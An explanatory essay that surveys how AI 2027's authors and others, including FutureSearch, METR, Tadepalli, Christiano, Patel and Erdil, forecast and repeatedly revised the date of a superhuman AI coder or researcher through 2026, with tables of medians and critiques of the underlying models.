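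FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also used this method and reached a much later date. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, its forecasters endorsed the approach but judged most of the gaps to be larger. For example, they thought AI would take 18 months to learn to work without outside feedback, while Lifland estimated six months and Jurkovic three. The median gaps add up to about 75 months for FutureSearch, 43 for Lifland and 33 for Jurkovic.

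| Median date for a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons, April 2025 | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Benchmark and gaps, April 2025 | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| All things considered, April 2025 | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| Time horizons, revised May 2025 | 2029 | – | – |
| Benchmark and gaps, revised May 2025 | 2030 | – | – |

### The curve and its critics

Critics in 2025 objected most to the shape of the time-horizon curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, even without help from AI. On that assumption, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2028.

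This makes the date strangely insensitive to how good AI already is. With a working year of 2,000 hours, the arithmetic for Lifland's ten-year requirement is:

| Horizon in March 2025 | Doublings needed | Wait with equal doublings | Wait if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes (actual) | 16.3 | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 seconds (imagined) | 22.2 | 8.3 years | 3.4 years |

An AI with a horizon 60 times shorter would reach the milestone only four months later. A forecast like this depends mostly on the assumed 10%, for which there was little data.

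The assumption has some basis. Someone who can manage a one-month project can usually manage a two-month one, so later doublings may be easier. An AI that could do any task people can do, whatever its length, would also have no limit on its horizon. These arguments support some upward bend in the curve, but they don't establish when it begins or how sharp it is.

The authors agreed that a graph they had used to promote the scenario did not show a typical run of their model, and they withdrew one of their arguments for the bending curve. They also accepted that dropping RE-Bench might be better. Their method required them to guess the maximum RE-Bench score, which they defended as better than fitting no curve at all.

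*Comments on AI 2027* objected more generally to adding up gaps, because researchers discover new ones once AI closes those they know about. A reply argued that earlier benchmarks had been much further from real work, but admitted that people once made this mistake about chess. The planning fallacy works the same way, since forecasters can list only the obstacles they have thought of. Lifland and Jurkovic did add an item for unknown gaps, with medians of 5.5 and 3 months respectively, while FutureSearch allowed almost 15 months.

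Lifland and Jurkovic later found a mistake in how their code modelled the feedback. The code was supposed to raise the speed-up gradually as AI approached the superhuman coder. In one example they give, the speed-up should have been 1.87 halfway there, but the code produced 3.06. They say correcting this moves the model's median about nine months later.

### How reality compared with the scenario

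Early in 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that events had moved, on average, about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the superhuman coder would arrive 35 months after AI 2027's publication instead of 23, in March 2028 rather than March 2027. By August the authors had raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, which implies a date between May and December 2027.

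The average combined very different results. Benchmark scores and data centre construction were fairly close to the scenario, and AI companies' revenue was at first 80% of the predicted level but later exceeded it. But the authors estimated that AI had helped researchers only 17% as much as they had predicted. This error matters most because the scenario's later dates all depend on that help.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a harsher comparison. The 2025 forecast was that AI could by now complete software tasks that take people months. Naam calculates that this overstates what agents do reliably on OpenAI's real research by a factor of more than 100. METR's task times are longer than an expert would need, as the forecasters knew, but this explains only part of the gap.

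### Dates that moved both ways

In December 2025 the group replaced the original model with one that forecasts when AI will become an "automated coder", meaning that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the new model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point. With Lifland's median settings, AI was then speeding up software research by a factor of only 1.1.

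| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | In 2027 | In 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April revision partly to new models, which had continued the fast trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo therefore shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one. That cut removes 1.6 doublings, which accounts for about six months of the year-and-a-half change in his forecast. The same model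 had already affected his estimate of the trend, so he may have counted some of the evidence from it twice.

By August the authors were less comfortable with time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. A speed-up of 1 means no help, so they assumed that the amount above 1 grows exponentially:

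**wait = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (speed-up now − 1))**

Kokotajlo's medians were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20. These give a wait of 21 months, until May 2028. The starting figure is the hardest to know, and changing only that has a large effect:

| Present speed-up of coding | Basis | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
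| 1.04 | Low estimate from METR's second trial | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | High estimate from the same trial | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | September 2027 |

METR thought its own estimates were too low, and staff surveys are probably too high, so the extremes are unlikely. Still, the measurements available in August were consistent with dates more than two and a half years apart.

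Methods based on time horizons, coding speed-ups and AI companies' revenue gave similar dates, which encouraged the authors. They described their timelines as only slightly shorter, although Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved by about half a year. The agreement between the methods is less reassuring than it looks, because the same people chose the settings for all three and already had a date in mind.

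### The November forecasts

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030.

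They inferred from METR's figures that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the real acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings. Under the usual formula for labour and compute, with a labour exponent of 0.55, all research labour would have to become 2.6 times as productive to speed up progress that much. In August Kokotajlo had estimated a productivity multiplier of 2 for coding alone. They looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

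They used several methods to find a new date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
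| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming a software intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Keep only runs of their own model that reach 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

In the fourth row, the July figure assumes that AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, and the December figure assumes that staff reports are accurate. The last row comes from simulating many possible futures and discarding those that did not match the new estimate. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 produces later dates, because most of the remaining runs had a larger speed-up.

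The first method assumes no further acceleration, so its early date doesn't depend on future feedback. Progress at about twice the historical pace until July or September 2027 equals roughly a year and a half of progress at the historical pace, so the forecast assumes that very little work remains. If five years of progress at the historical pace remained, the same doubled pace would take until the middle of 2029.

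That assumption is open to doubt. In the median run they kept, AI had matched a typical human researcher's judgement about research by September 2026. But people at OpenAI were still supplying the main ideas, and METR found that models did worse on work that requires judgement. Anthropic's internal models may have better judgement, but the public evidence doesn't show it.

### Sound updating or overreaction

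Forecasters should change their dates as evidence comes in, and the AI 2027 forecasters have moved theirs both earlier and later. They moved the dates earlier three times in 2026, which is only weak evidence of bias. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would be earlier one time in eight.

The size of the November revision is harder to judge, because it relied mainly on one report from which Anthropic had removed the best evidence. Suppose a forecaster's model gave a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7, and METR was eight times as likely to report what it did if the speed-up was real as if it was not. Her probability should then rise to 25%, and evidence three times as strong would raise it to 50%. But if she gave the model only half the weight, and gave the other half to an estimate of 15%, she would have started at 9.5% and should now be at 46%.

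A large revision can be right if the forecasters already suspected that their model was too confident. Keeping only the runs that match 1.7 goes further, because it treats that figure as certain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3, of which AI's 80% share would be a speed-up of about 1.23. The authors did use other evidence in their final forecasts, though they name METR's report as the biggest single influence.

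The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then decided that people were overreacting. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more computing power for experiments. It would be odd if Anthropic had not done so. The added computing power could explain some of the acceleration, which is a good reason to doubt that AI accounts for 80% of it. But if the company bought the chips because AI is useful, the effects of AI and computing power are hard to separate.

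He also thinks that staff exaggerate how much AI speeds up their work. He calculates that if AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI. He derives an overall speedup of only 1.10 to 1.12 times from the trade-offs OpenAI's researchers said they would accept, though he expects the true figure to be higher. He cites Google DeepMind's return to the front of the field as further evidence, because a rival with weaker internal AI should have fallen behind if such AI were decisive.

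Tadepalli's most important point is that METR studied the automation of AI research, so its report can't show how quickly a superhuman AI researcher would lead to AI that outperforms experts in every field. That step may require data from outside the laboratory, which faster research would not supply. His objection applies much more to the forecast for all white-collar work than to the one for AI research.

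Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position in between, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In *AI #194* he writes that there has been "too much updating", partly because people were catching up on evidence they should have accepted earlier. He also warns against treating an uneventful 2027 as proof that the forecasters were foolish.

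### Christiano, Patel and the sceptics

Paul Christiano, who lost his bets on self-driving cars, said in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, that there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. In 2023 he gave transformative AI a 30% chance within ten years, or about 3.5% a year if spread evenly. His estimate for the coming year is roughly ten times as high, though the two estimates are for different milestones. Christiano recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation but was speaking for himself.

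Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. His main reason is AI's progress in mathematics, from failing school-level contest problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours this autumn.

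He accepts that AI is better at solving well-defined problems than at inventing new theories. But he thinks this matters less in AI research, where a company mainly wants a method that works and does not need to know why. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A researcher friend of his believes people could have invented it two years earlier by combining known ideas.

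The analogy is weak here because a computer can check a proof with little computation, but testing an idea for training a large model may require an expensive training run. Patel's argument therefore works best for improvements that show up in small experiments.

These changes of mind are not independent, because Christiano, Patel and the AI Futures Project were all responding to much the same evidence, and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped Patel with his essay.

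Early in 2025, Ege Erdil's median for automating remote work was 2045, and he now gives 2040 for full automation. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. If we use 50% for Kokotajlo, reaching 2029 without an explosion would favour Erdil's forecast by a factor of only 1.6, while an explosion before then would favour Kokotajlo's by a factor of 2.5.

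Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will change more slowly and set the pace of AI's effects on society. A new drug, for instance, still needs clinical trials however quickly AI discovers it. Their view is compatible with a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, because a laboratory can automate its own research long before hospitals or governments adapt.

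Kapoor and colleagues also have direct evidence on the research milestone. They asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They conclude that agents cannot yet do such work, and that tests with easily checked answers give a misleading impression of how close agents are to doing it. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which would show whether agents are improving at this work as quickly as the November forecasts require.

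### Anthropic's date

Anthropic made an even bolder forecast than *AI 2027*. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027.

Late in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt calculated that on a timeline consistent with Anthropic's forecast, AI's time horizon would have to double in less than a month, even before AI had doubled the pace of research. He expected it to double about every five and a half months. Doubling every month for a year would multiply the horizon by about 4,100, compared with about 4.5 at the rate he expected.

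Greenblatt's rate now looks a little slow, since Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months in April. But METR has measured nothing close to monthly doublings, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index is still below 50%.

Anthropic will therefore probably miss its forecast date. If the kind of AI it described arrives at the end of 2027, the wait will have been about 1.4 times as long as forecast, the same ratio as for the median nuclear project. If it arrives in 2040, the ratio will be more than seven.
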